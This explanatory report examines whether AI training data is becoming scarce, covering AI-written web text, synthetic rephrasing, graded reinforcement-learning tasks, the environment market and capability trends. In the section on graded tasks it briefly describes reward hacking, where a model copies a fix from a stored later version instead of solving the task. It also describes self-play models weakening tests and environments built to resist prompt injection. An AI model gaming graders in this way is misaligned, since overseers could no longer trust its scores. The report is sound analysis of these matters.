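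Neither survey tested this. For a fair test, researchers would filter text from, say, 2021 and 2026 in the same way, train identical models on equal amounts of each, and compare the models' results on human writing and rare facts. They would also need to account for other changes in the web, since newer pages cover later events and come from a different mix of sites. Researchers cannot infer the answer from the progress of commercial models, because developers change their filters, model designs and post-training at the same time.

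AI has already changed the style of the text that developers collect. Bestvater and colleagues compared pages published after ChatGPT's release in snapshots from 2023 and 2026. Em dashes became about twice as frequent, as did a group of words that models favour, such as "delve" and "testament". Commas before the last item in a list rose by 63%. A model trained on these pages may exaggerate such habits. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list this kind of exaggeration as one of four failures that researchers have called model collapse. But changes in punctuation are weak evidence that a model would reason worse or know less.

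Developers could try to remove AI-written pages, but current detectors would catch only some of them. If 32.8% of English-only pages contain AI text, a filter with Open Pangram's measured error rates would reduce that share to about 12% and discard 4.5% of the human-written pages. It would discard more than a quarter of the human-written pages that combine English with another language. In other languages, it would miss nearly two-thirds of the AI text.

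Even if every AI-written page were worthless, the loss of text would be modest for now. If demand doubles every year, removing 24% of the supply would make training run out of new text about five months sooner. If the AI-written share kept rising by 8.1 points a year, it would reach half of all pages in late 2029, and removing that half would make the text run out a year sooner. The effect could be smaller, because quality filters probably already reject many of these pages.

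Common Crawl's snapshots from before ChatGPT are still public, so developers can keep adding new pages to a large body of human text instead of replacing it. But those snapshots do not cover events, products and research that appeared after 2022. To learn about these, a model must rely on newer pages, perhaps a third of which already show signs of AI use.

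## What does machine-written text add to pretraining?

Developers who deliberately generate training text with models can choose the topics and discard poor results. The experiments that produced model collapse included neither step. How well such text can replace human writing depends on what the model adds to the documents it started from.

### Ways to produce the text

In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing document in new words or another format, such as an encyclopedia article. The facts come from the document, so the model needs little knowledge of its own. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) reports an early test in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on web pages and documents rephrased as questions and answers predicted held-out text better than models trained on twice as much real data.

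In textbook-style generation, a model is given a topic instead of a document and writes from what it learned in training. Cosmopedia, a public dataset described in *BeyondWeb* (2025), contains more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories that the open model Mixtral wrote from a set list of topics. Such text can repeat the model's mistakes and tends to lack variety. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay on training data, reports that Claude wrote about the Lighthouse of Alexandria three times out of four when asked for a short story about a historic event. Giving a model a Wikipedia article to work from keeps its facts accurate.

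Developers can also have a model write questions about a document and answer them from the text. This form of rephrasing produces the kind of exchange that people have with chatbots, which is rare on the web. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* paper estimated that less than 2.7% of web text is conversational.

### One page's route through a pipeline

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) explains how the chip company NVIDIA rewrote part of Common Crawl. Software extracts the text from each web page, checks that it is in English and removes the page if it is a near-copy of another.

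Three classifiers then rate the page. Each sorts all pages into 20 bands of about equal size, and the page's final band is the highest of its three ratings. To find out which bands help a model, the researchers continued training a partly trained model with 8 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, 34% of them from the band under test. They used the results to group the bands into five quality levels.

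If the flossing page reaches the top level, the software splits it into segments, because the model that rewrites the text left out details when given long passages. That model, which has 12 billion parameters, then rewrites the segments in five ways: as an encyclopedia article, a concise passage, an extract of the useful knowledge, an organised list and a set of questions and answers. In one published example, the question is what flossing can prevent, and the answer is both cavities and gum disease.

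A clean-up program removes unfinished or very short results and cuts stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:". It then adds the questions and answers to the end of the original segment. A page at the lowest level would get only the encyclopedia-style rewrite, which is meant to remove errors and clutter.

The pipeline produced about 1.5 trillion synthetic tokens from 451 billion tokens of high-quality text, bringing the total to 4.4 times the original. But according to Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, training on the original text 4.4 times would be worth about as much as training once on four times as much distinct text. Rephrasing is therefore worthwhile only if a model learns more from a rewritten page than from seeing the original again.

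### Tests against ordinary web text

Su and colleagues compared their dataset with DCLM, a strictly filtered collection of human-written web pages. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. The model trained on the best part of the new dataset, nearly half of which was synthetic, scored 59.0% on the MMLU exam, compared with 53.4% for the model trained on DCLM. The researchers had also changed the quality filters and text extraction method, so the synthetic text accounts for an unknown part of the gain.

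Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on several wordings of the same facts instead of repeating the same sentences many times, according to *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025). The article reports improved results on SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual questions. This supports the idea that rephrasing helps a model remember facts, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning.

*BeyondWeb* reports some of the largest gains, although DatologyAI, which produced it, sells data curation and has an interest in the result. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens averaged 63.7% on 14 tests with DatologyAI's data, 61.1% with the high-quality synthetic text from NVIDIA's dataset, and 56.6% with RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset. DatologyAI rephrased carefully selected pages, so part of its seven-point lead over RedPajama probably comes from the selection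 rather than the rephrasing.

The company's smaller experiments separate these effects better. Each trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens.

| Training text | Average on 14 tests |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of web text, read twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion tokens of distinct web text | 46.2% |
| Web text and a model's continuations of it | 46.2% |
| Web text and summaries of it | 46.7% |
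| Web text and Cosmopedia | 47.1% |
| Good web text and rephrased low-quality pages | 48.6% |
| Good web text and rephrased versions of the same text | 49.2% |
| DatologyAI's full method | 50.4% |

Rephrasing the same text did 3.7 points better than training on it twice, and 3 points better than doubling the supply of human text. However, the shortage in this experiment was mild, since a second 10 billion tokens of human writing added only 0.7 points over repeating the first. *BeyondWeb* also acknowledges that the test of continuations was flawed because the generator had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and could add knowledge from elsewhere.

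A much larger experiment at Meta had more mixed results. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. They measured the loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other kinds of English text. Rephrased text alone was no better than ordinary web text, and textbook-style text alone was clearly worse. But at larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text needed only a fifth to a tenth as many tokens as web text alone to reach the same loss.

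That speed-up is relative to unfiltered Common Crawl, which contains a lot of text that any developer would discard. Rephrasing text into clear English partly acts as a strong filter, so the gain over carefully selected pages would probably be smaller. Kang and colleagues also found that larger models tolerated less synthetic text, and the models they tested were far smaller than leading models.

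*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, by Hugging Face and two academic partners, compares many formats for rewriting web pages under the same conditions. The models had 1.2 billion parameters and were each trained on 21 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. DCLM, a web-text dataset, gave an average score of 13.8 on 12 tests. Rewriting pages as mathematics problems raised the average to 15.3 and tables raised it to 14.8, while an encyclopedia style lowered it to 13.1. With a better generator, the table format reached 17.2.

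The gains were uneven. Tables raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 9.3 to 7.7. The researchers warn that some of the improvement may come from training text that resembles the test questions. If so, a model's scores could rise more than its usefulness to users.

*It's All Training* (2026) reports that a 600-million-parameter model trained without any ordinary web text beat two models of the same size and design by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. It was trained on SYNTH, a fully synthetic dataset of questions, reasoning and answers. One comparison model was trained on about 17 passes through English Wikipedia, and the other on 1.2 passes through a collection of educational PDFs. Both comparison models also received extra training in answering questions.

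SYNTH scored lower than DCLM in Hugging Face's comparison, 10.0 to 13.8. The two studies used different tests and different human text, so they do not directly contradict each other. But the other study compared SYNTH with 17 passes over Wikipedia, which is a weak baseline, so its result is little evidence for giving up web text.

### The best share of synthetic text

Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rephrased text in pretraining data was about 30%. The figure is approximate because their main experiments tested 33%, and their finer search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between. For textbook-style text, the best share was under 5% for small models and somewhat more for larger ones.

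In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, the best share of machine-written text was 60% to 80%, and every share from 10% to 90% beat the baseline. The choice of measure may explain much of the disagreement. Meta's researchers measured how well models predicted natural text, which favours training on natural text. Hugging Face's tests include many questions about facts and passages, and rephrased text resembles those questions.

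Both studies favour a mixture of human and machine-written text. When Hugging Face's researchers removed the human text, the average test score fell from 14.3 to 12.3 with machine-written tutorials, but only from 15.3 to 15.2 with machine-written mathematics problems. Much of the loss was on tests of ordinary language and common sense.

Variety within the synthetic text also matters. One generator followed the instructions every time, but 115 of 1,000 sampled outputs began with the same text. Another wrote complete solutions only 68% of the time, but its openings varied much more, and models trained on its text performed better.

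### Synthetic text in recent models

Developers now generate synthetic text in quantities comparable to whole training datasets. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA produced 2.1 trillion new tokens by extending rephrasing to web pages in its second-highest quality tier. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for a family of models, the larger of whose training mixtures held 20 trillion. The synthetic tokens included about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 800 billion of code.

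These reports show that developers think the method is worth paying for. They show little about how much it helps, because nobody trained a second model of the same size without the synthetic text.

Small models can generate text with little compute. Hugging Face produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours. At that rate, rewriting the web into 100 trillion tokens would take about 3 million GPU-hours, or 30 hours on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

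Developers also reuse synthetic text that others have generated. About 70% of the training data for *Motif 3* came from NVIDIA's public Nemotron collection, which contains both human and synthetic text. If many models train on the same rewrites, one generator's errors or quirks can spread to all of them.

Translation can fill gaps in a language's training data. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA translated English documents into 12 languages of India. In tests with different shares of Indic text, 10% was enough to produce substantial gains, and higher shares added progressively less. A model can learn medical terms in Tamil from translations, for example, but it can't learn anything about India that the English documents leave out.

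### Can a model create information it lacks?

A common objection to synthetic data is that a model cannot produce information it does not have. Information theory gives this a precise form, called the data-processing inequality. Let W be the facts about the world, X a source document and Y a rewritten version that depends only on X. Then:

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

*I* stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reveals about another. If a page about a bridge contains no clue to the designer's name, rewriting the page cannot supply it.

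The inequality limits how much information a text contains, while training depends on how much of it a model extracts. If an encyclopedia were encrypted with a short key, someone with unlimited computing power could try every key and recover the articles, but a language model trained on the encrypted text would learn almost nothing. Decrypting the text adds no information in the formal sense, but makes it far more useful for training.

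*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops this reply into a theory. It defines epiplexity as the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data, leaving out whatever looks random to that learner. By this measure, transforming data can add useful structure without adding information in the older sense.

Rewriting can make a fact easier to learn because a language model learns to predict text in the order it appears. Training on "the bridge opened in 1932" teaches the model to give the year after the name of the bridge, but gives it less practice in naming the bridge when asked what opened in 1932. A generated question would provide that practice.

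The best evidence for this benefit comes from Hugging Face's comparison of formats. Models trained on web pages rewritten as mathematics problems scored 2.2 points higher than models trained on the same pages rewritten by the same generator as encyclopedia-style text. The difference must come from the form of the text, but the mathematics problems may have helped partly because they resemble the tests.

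Rewriting documents with a stronger model can also pass on that model's knowledge. The data processing inequality assumes that the rewrite depends only on the document, but the stronger model has learned from other text and may add facts the document omits, such as the name of a bridge's designer. This gives a small developer a cheap way to obtain knowledge that another company's model already has. It does not add knowledge that the best models lack.

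Selecting the best machine-written text also adds value. If 10% of a generator's rewrites contain an error, and a checker catches 80% of those while wrongly rejecting 5% of the good ones, only about 2.3% of the remaining rewrites contain an error. A model trained on the selected text therefore learns from more accurate examples than the generator produces on its own, even though the generator itself has not improved.

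*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a more active kind of selection. When a model stops improving, the researchers train the generator that produces its training text to write clearly, stay faithful to the source and help the model learn what it hasn't yet learned. In one example, web scraping had inserted a chemical's name into a sentence about plant embryos, and the generator removed it.

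The classifiers used to check text quality also make mistakes. After NVIDIA began training Nemotron 3 Nano, it discovered that its classifiers were giving high scores to some translated advertisements and everyday conversations.

### What remains without a stronger teacher

The developer of the world's best model cannot get training text from a better one, but it can still use a model to rewrite its documents in a different form. Several experiments suggest that the model doing the rewriting does not need to be strong.

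Kang and colleagues found that a generator with 8 billion parameters produced better text than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better and sometimes worse. In Hugging Face's tests, a generator with 1 billion parameters was almost as good as one with 12 billion, even when its text was used to train a model with 6.2 billion. If knowledge from the generator were the main benefit, larger generators should have done better.

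*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a more direct test. Researchers used the EntiGraph method to generate varied texts from a set of source documents, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on those texts. They first generated the texts with GPT-4 Turbo, then with a model about as capable as the one they were training. Even with this second generator, the trained model improved steadily as the synthetic text grew to 334 million tokens. The rewriting method also mattered, since EntiGraph and plain rephrasing led to different rates of improvement with the same generator.

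This shows that a model can gain from text written by an equally capable model. But it concerns learning the contents of particular documents after ordinary pretraining, and 334 million tokens is tiny compared with the trillions used to train a leading model. In Hugging Face's tests, even the small generators had been trained on far more text than the models they helped to train. A closer test would compare two successors to a leading model, one trained on that model's rewrites of its own training text and the other on fresh human text.

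A leading developer can also train its own teacher model. According to *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, laboratories train large models they never release and use them to generate text for smaller, cheaper ones. The larger model learns more from the same documents, and the smaller model picks up some of this from the generated text. The developer is using extra computation to learn more from its existing text, much as Kim and colleagues did with groups of models. This improves the model that customers use but leaves open how to improve the teacher.

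Developers can still select correct machine-written text wherever they have a reliable way to check it. A program can check many mathematical answers and much computer code. Checking a claim about a hospital or a chemical reaction may take a person or an experiment, and the results would be new information that rewriting existing text could not provide.

### What the AI Index found

Stanford's annual AI Index is often cited for a less hopeful conclusion. In Stefaan Verhulst's summary of the Index, published by Data Stewards (2026), a training programme for data managers, mixing real and synthetic data can speed up training, but the resulting models do not outperform those trained on "high-quality real data".

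According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, mixtures of real and machine-written text can speed up training by as much as five to ten times "without surpassing real data in final model performance". The report itself does not use the words "high-quality" in this finding. It links to the study by Kang and colleagues, which reports the same speed-up.

That study is poor support for the second half of the statement. Kang and colleagues fitted a scaling law to each kind of training data and estimated E, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Every mixture of real and synthetic text had a lower E than Common Crawl alone, and the lowest E came from the mixture in which one-third of the text was rephrased in clear English. These are projections from small models, so they do not prove that mixtures would be better at large scale, but they suggest the opposite of the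 AI Index's claim. The study also did not compare mixtures with high-quality human text, because its web text was unfiltered.

Other experiments did make that comparison. Mixtures beat DCLM in NVIDIA's and Hugging Face's tests and beat selected web text in DatologyAI's. All of these runs trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer on fixed token budgets, so they don't show whether the advantage would last in the largest training runs.

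The AI Index's broader judgement is better supported. Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real data in pretraining. It noted that models trained only on synthetic text had succeeded mainly at small sizes or on narrow tasks. Its example is the SynthLLM family from *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025), whose synthetic training material for mathematical reasoning was still derived from an existing collection of pretraining documents.

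If demand for text doubles every year, cutting the tokens needed to a fifth would postpone a shortage by a little over two years, and cutting them to a tenth by a little over three. The real delay is likely to be shorter, because Epoch AI's forecast already assumes that developers filter web text and repeat what they keep, and rephrasing partly replaces both practices. The twofold saving in *Rephrasing the Web*, measured against a filtered dataset, would postpone the shortage by one year.

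## Are graded tasks and expert knowledge now the scarce data?

Running a program can produce new information that rewriting a document cannot, such as whether a model's code passes its tests. Developers use automatic checks like this in reinforcement learning, where the resulting training signal is called a verifiable reward. The fourth premise of the case against a data limit is that graded tasks can replace text. If that is true, the question becomes who can supply the tasks.

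### How a test replaces a worked solution

Suppose a calendar program miscounts the days between two dates when a leap day falls between them. A developer gives a model a copy of the program and tools for editing and running code, which together form a reinforcement learning environment. The task consists of an instruction to fix the bug and a grader, here a set of tests with known answers. One test might check that the program counts 29 days from 1 February to 1 March 2024.

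The model makes eight attempts, which differ because it chooses each token partly at random. One attempt rewrites the leap-year rule, while another adds a day to every answer. The grader gives 1 to each attempt that passes all the tests and 0 to the others. If two attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. A widely used algorithm called GRPO compares each attempt with that average:

advantage = score − average score of the group

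The passing attempts have an advantage of +0.75 and the failing ones −0.25. Training makes the tokens in the passing attempts slightly more probable and those in the failing attempts slightly less probable. The updated model then tries this task and others again. People supplied the program and the tests, but nobody had to write a solution for the model to copy.

If all eight attempts at a task pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. With 64 attempts, a task that the model solves 2% of the time has a 73% chance of producing at least one success. If the model solves it 0.1% of the time, the chance falls to 6%. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the RL environment industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, and several wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%. One suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Tasks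 therefore become less useful as a model improves, and developers need a continuing supply of harder ones.

The grader must also be sound. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing the task, for example by finding the fix in a later version of the program that was stored with the files. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality.

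Graded practice also depends on what the model learned from text, because it can reinforce only solutions the model sometimes finds. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites 2025 research that found verifiable rewards mainly sharpen reasoning the original model could already produce.

### More tasks or more kinds of task

A larger set of similar tasks may add little. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model once on 25,000 coding problems and once on 81,000. Performance levelled off early in both cases, and the larger set did not bring a proportional gain.

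They had more success with 20,000 problems written by a model. The model based each problem on a piece of existing code, then made it harder or easier depending on how often a solver succeeded. In one example, the solver had to count the combinations of dice that add up to a given total, and succeeded in seven of eight attempts. When the writing model limited the number of dice, the solver succeeded in two of eight. Adding such problems to the original 25,000 improved coding results without extra training computation. On most measures, the combined set also produced better results than the set of 81,000 human problems.

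In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested variety more directly. They built 400 environments by hand, for tasks such as sorting lists, solving Sudoku puzzles and finding integrals. Each can generate endless problems, and the software raises the difficulty whenever the model gets 90% right. When the researchers fixed the sorting problems at an easy level, the model soon mastered them all and stopped learning.

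Zeng and colleagues then trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Every model did better with more environments, even though one could have supplied unlimited problems. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original 136,000 problems. Training it on all 400 environments raised its average on six reasoning tests by 3.37 points. Further training on the old problems instead added 0.49 points and used more than three times the computation.

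These gains may shrink as the number of environments grows. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that models learning to use software tools gained more when the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 than when it rose from 75 to 85. However, the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the comparison is weak evidence of diminishing returns.

Developers can also reuse tasks. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that repeated practice on a small set of mathematics problems was nearly as effective as using a larger set. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which training on the same problems for up to 25 passes worked almost as well as training on fresh ones. In pretraining, repeated text begins to lose much of its value after about four passes. Graded problems probably stay useful for longer because the model writes new attempts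 on every pass, so it never trains on exactly the same text. But repeating a problem cannot help once the model solves it every time.

### Models that set their own tasks

The most ambitious answer to a shortage of tasks is to have the model invent them. *Absolute Zero* (2025) introduced a method in which one model proposes and solves coding tasks, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. The method uses no outside examples.

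Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to real software in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. Their 32-billion-parameter model alternates between planting bugs and repairing them. To plant a bug, it explores a program, works out how to run the tests and removes or reverts some code. It also weakens the tests so that they no longer catch the bug. Software then checks that the original tests passed before the change and fail after it. When repairing a bug, the model sees which tests are missing and must make them pass again. To prevent cheating, the researchers delete the program's edit history and restore the original tests before grading.

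The trained model's solve rate was 10.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, and 7.8 points higher on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The model also stayed ahead of one trained on the same programs with human-written fault descriptions and tests. But the instructions for planting bugs mattered, because when the researchers simply asked for a bug, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1.

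This is strong evidence that developers can generate coding tasks without paying people to write each one. But the method still needs human-written programs. Wei and colleagues point out that a model practising with only a Python interpreter could master Python without learning what is in real codebases.

Systems with less outside material tend to stall or get worse. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, review several that did so after improving quickly. In one, the model drifted towards trivial problems whose answer was the input. Liu and colleagues also measured how much a solver could learn from each round of self-written tasks, and found that the amount fluctuated sharply instead of rising. Their experiments were small and their measure is new, but the results support the argument that these systems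 need a continuing supply of outside information.

According to *R-Diverse* (2026), training can also stagnate when new tasks are worded differently but exercise the same reasoning skills. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), showing the task-writing model up to five human examples at a time kept training more stable. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which models trained on their own tasks improved on the original model but levelled off below models trained with outside answers. *SWE-growth* (2026) notes that even a valid machine-made software repair task may be useless to a particular model. A small amount of human material therefore seems to help a lot, but training without any has not worked reliably.

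### Fields without automatic checks

Developers can grade a program with a unit test, but they have no comparable test for a legal strategy or a difficult conversation with a patient. If skills learned on graded tasks carried over to such work, developers would not need separate data for every profession.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter model in several ways, each with 5,000 prompts. Some versions were rewarded for matching known answers. Another was trained on open-ended chat requests, with its responses scored by a reward model trained on human preferences. The last column of the table gives the percentage of comparisons that the model won against a reference model, with a third model as judge.

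| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics with known answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Questions from many subjects with known answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The gains from training on mathematics transferred almost fully to coding but only partly to open-ended requests. A model trained on 46 times as many checked questions did not close the gap, scoring 30.3 on open-ended requests. Most of the gain in mathematics and coding came from the first 1,000 prompts, while open-ended performance kept improving with more chat prompts. The remaining shortage in this experiment was of human judgement, which the reward model had learned from a large collection of preferences. But chat is only a rough stand-in for professional work, and the judge may share some of the reward model's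 biases.

Training on graded tasks in one field does not always improve performance in another either. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training helped models solve puzzles but often made them worse at coding.

Developers can try to extend grading to new fields. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a model check another model's answer against written criteria, point by point, and turns the result into a reward. Writing the criteria takes expert work. Doctors wrote 48,000 of them for HealthBench, a medical test described in the paper. *Closing the Loop* (2026) has a model translate legal sources into programs. A translation earns full reward if the program passes its tests, partial reward if it is only well formed, and none otherwise. This makes some legal reasoning checkable, but someone must first establish what the law requires in the test cases.

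When a task has no correct answer to check against, the quality of the grading limits how much a model can improve. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) acknowledges that its model can improve only as far as the quality of its reward model allows.

### The case that the shortage has moved

Will DePue, in *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026), argues that data, more than computing power or new methods, now limits how much work AI can automate. The web supplied text for pretraining and later a stock of mathematics and coding problems, but in his view developers are "quickly running dry of hard tasks". They most lack unpublished knowledge, such as a company's undocumented procedures. In the terms used earlier, this is mainly a shortage of coverage. DePue thinks today's models would be as good at accounting or legal advice as at programming if developers had equally rich data for those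 fields. He calls for a data-collection project on the scale of the largest data-centre programmes.

*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* gives the best supporting example, a comparison of programming with science. Programmers have left 28 million public repositories, which record each change and often the discussion behind it, while scientific papers mostly report the end result and leave out the failed experiments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) similarly argues that the bottleneck has moved from model capacity to the supply of experience.

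But coding has both abundant records and automatic tests that are easy to run, so AI's success there doesn't show which matters more. If the tests matter more, buying an accounting firm's files would help less than DePue expects unless someone also found a way to grade the work.

His figures for the data market are rough but plausible. He puts payments to outside suppliers at about $7 billion a year. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 feature on the industry, reports estimates from investors and insiders of over $10 billion for 2025, but says no good statistics exist. The two figures may cover different kinds of spending.

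DePue also repeats a rumour that Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data, has $2 billion in revenue. According to documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, gross revenue was $614 million for the first half of 2026, or about $1.2 billion a year. The rumour could still be right if it refers to a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve.

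His forecast of over $100 billion a year by 2030 needs much faster growth than his argument supports. Spending would have to increase fourteenfold from $7 billion, or nearly double every year for four years. He calls a more than tenfold increase "quite reasonable", but a tenfold increase would bring spending to only $70 billion. If spending was $10 billion in 2025, growth of 58% a year would be enough. Mercor is growing faster than that, since its revenue for half of 2026 was 70% above its 2025 total, but one company can grow by taking business from others.

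The forecast also assumes that developers will eventually spend about as much on data as on computation, but they are far from doing so. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026.

DePue's figure of 300 trillion tokens for useful public text matches Epoch AI's effective stock, not the smaller amount of distinct text.

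### What limits the supply of tasks

Barber and Denain found that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. At those prices, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks, excluding the cost of the environments. A simple copy of a website for models to practise on costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack can cost around $300,000. SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies selling environments and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites. At $20,000 each, 300 of them would cost $6 million, a small sum for a company of that size.

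Developers may be willing to pay much more for good tasks, because poor ones waste computation. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), who sell environments themselves, estimated in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that a difficult task would soon need 500,000 tokens per attempt. With 64 attempts at $15 per million tokens, one training run would spend $480 on the task, and five runs would spend $2,400. They predicted that laboratories would soon spend a few thousand dollars to create each task, but most prices that Barber and Denain heard were lower.

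The estimate is also sensitive to its assumptions. The $15 is the price customers pay, not the cost of running the model. A post from Redwood Research estimated that the computation for a hard programming task costs $10 to $1,000, though a commenter thought this was at least ten times too low.

Spending more money may not produce good tasks quickly. Peter McIntyre, chief executive of Trajectory Labs, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that a lack of human expertise severely limits how fast anyone can build environments. His company makes environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Designing them takes specialists in attacking AI systems, and he says there are "only so many" top specialists to hire. He warns that rushing the work would "just produce slop".

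McIntyre sells environments to several leading developers, so he benefits if they believe good ones are scarce. He also knows the work first-hand, and other people in the industry partly agree with him. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was not especially hard, but that managing them and checking their work was. Another interviewee worried about contractors who secretly use language models to write the tasks. These accounts suggest that reliable supervision is often what is in short supply, and that experts themselves are scarce only in narrow specialities. Most of the interviewees who discussed the bottleneck also sell or build environments, so their agreement is not fully independent.

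### Will money and better models supply them?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects developers to overcome the shortage, telling Transformer that "the market economy will find a way." High prices attract suppliers, and better models can write and check more of the tasks. A system that learned as efficiently as a person would also need far fewer tasks. Transformer reports guesses that laboratories already use around 20% of their computation to generate data. That would be $3.8 billion of OpenAI's projected $19 billion in computation spending. DePue's figure doesn't include this amount, since it covers only outside suppliers.

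Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, replies that some of the necessary data does not exist yet. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, collecting enough recordings would take months, and the first attempt to train on them would probably fail. DePue similarly argues that efficient learning cannot replace information that nobody has recorded.

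The owners of the knowledge may also refuse to sell it. A reader replying to DePue objected that companies have little reason to hand over what gives them an advantage. The reader suggested that models instead learn on the job inside a customer's systems, without passing anything back to the developer. That would ease the shortage for the customer but would not improve the general model.

Prices could help to decide between these views. As developers spend more, the price of a task of given difficulty and reliability should rise if expert labour is the limit, and fall if suppliers and better models can keep up with demand. Total spending would rise in both cases, so it cannot show which view is right. Average prices are also hard to interpret while buyers keep asking for harder tasks.

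Researchers could learn more by giving a team of accountants and an AI system equal budgets to build training tasks, training identical models on each set, and testing both models on real accounts that neither had seen. In coding, results from Wei's and Sancaktar's teams already favour tasks written by models. Zeng and colleagues found that the leading models of 2025 could not maintain quality across a wider range of environments without human help. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that test needs repeating.

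Progress in poorly documented professions would also test DePue's view. If he is right, models should improve at accounting soon after developers buy accounting data, and hardly at all from more practice in coding. If they improve before anyone has collected such data, skills are transferring better than they did in Yin and colleagues' experiment, and the shortage of expert knowledge matters less than he believes.

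## Has the shortage slowed progress, and what do forecasters expect?

If a data shortage were already slowing AI progress, the best models should be improving more slowly than before. The broadest public measure shows no slowdown, but this is weaker evidence against a shortage than it seems, because developers may have made up for scarce text in other ways.

### Capability scores since GPT-4

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Using scores available on 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted two trend lines to the models that set a record when they came out. One covers reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer and which developers train heavily with reinforcement learning. The other covers earlier models without that training.

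The record score for non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The record for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since the first ones appeared in September 2024. Measured between individual models, the reasoning record rose by almost 15 points a year both up to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026.

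No model in the data beat that score over the summer, and by 1 September the trend line had passed 165. Such gaps have opened before. In mid-November 2025 the record was 3.7 points below the line, and new models from Google and OpenAI closed the gap within a month.

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for a change in the pace of AI progress using four measures of capability, including a mathematics index and METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Progress on the mathematics index and some of the other measures sped up when reasoning models arrived.

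Reasoning training does not account for all of the speed-up. The record barely moved in the year after GPT-4, but non-reasoning models gained about 11 points a year from April 2024 until GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year combines these slow and fast periods.

### How a shortage could stay hidden

The index measures the combined result of everything developers do. Suppose it had been rising by 6 points a year, then scarce text lowered that rate by 4 points while reinforcement learning raised it by 12. The index would now rise by 14 points a year, and no one could detect the loss from the index alone.

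In Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks, Tom Davidson says he thinks progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more high-quality web text, but that reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept up the overall pace. He doesn't estimate the size of the slowdown, and nobody can observe how fast progress would have been with more text.

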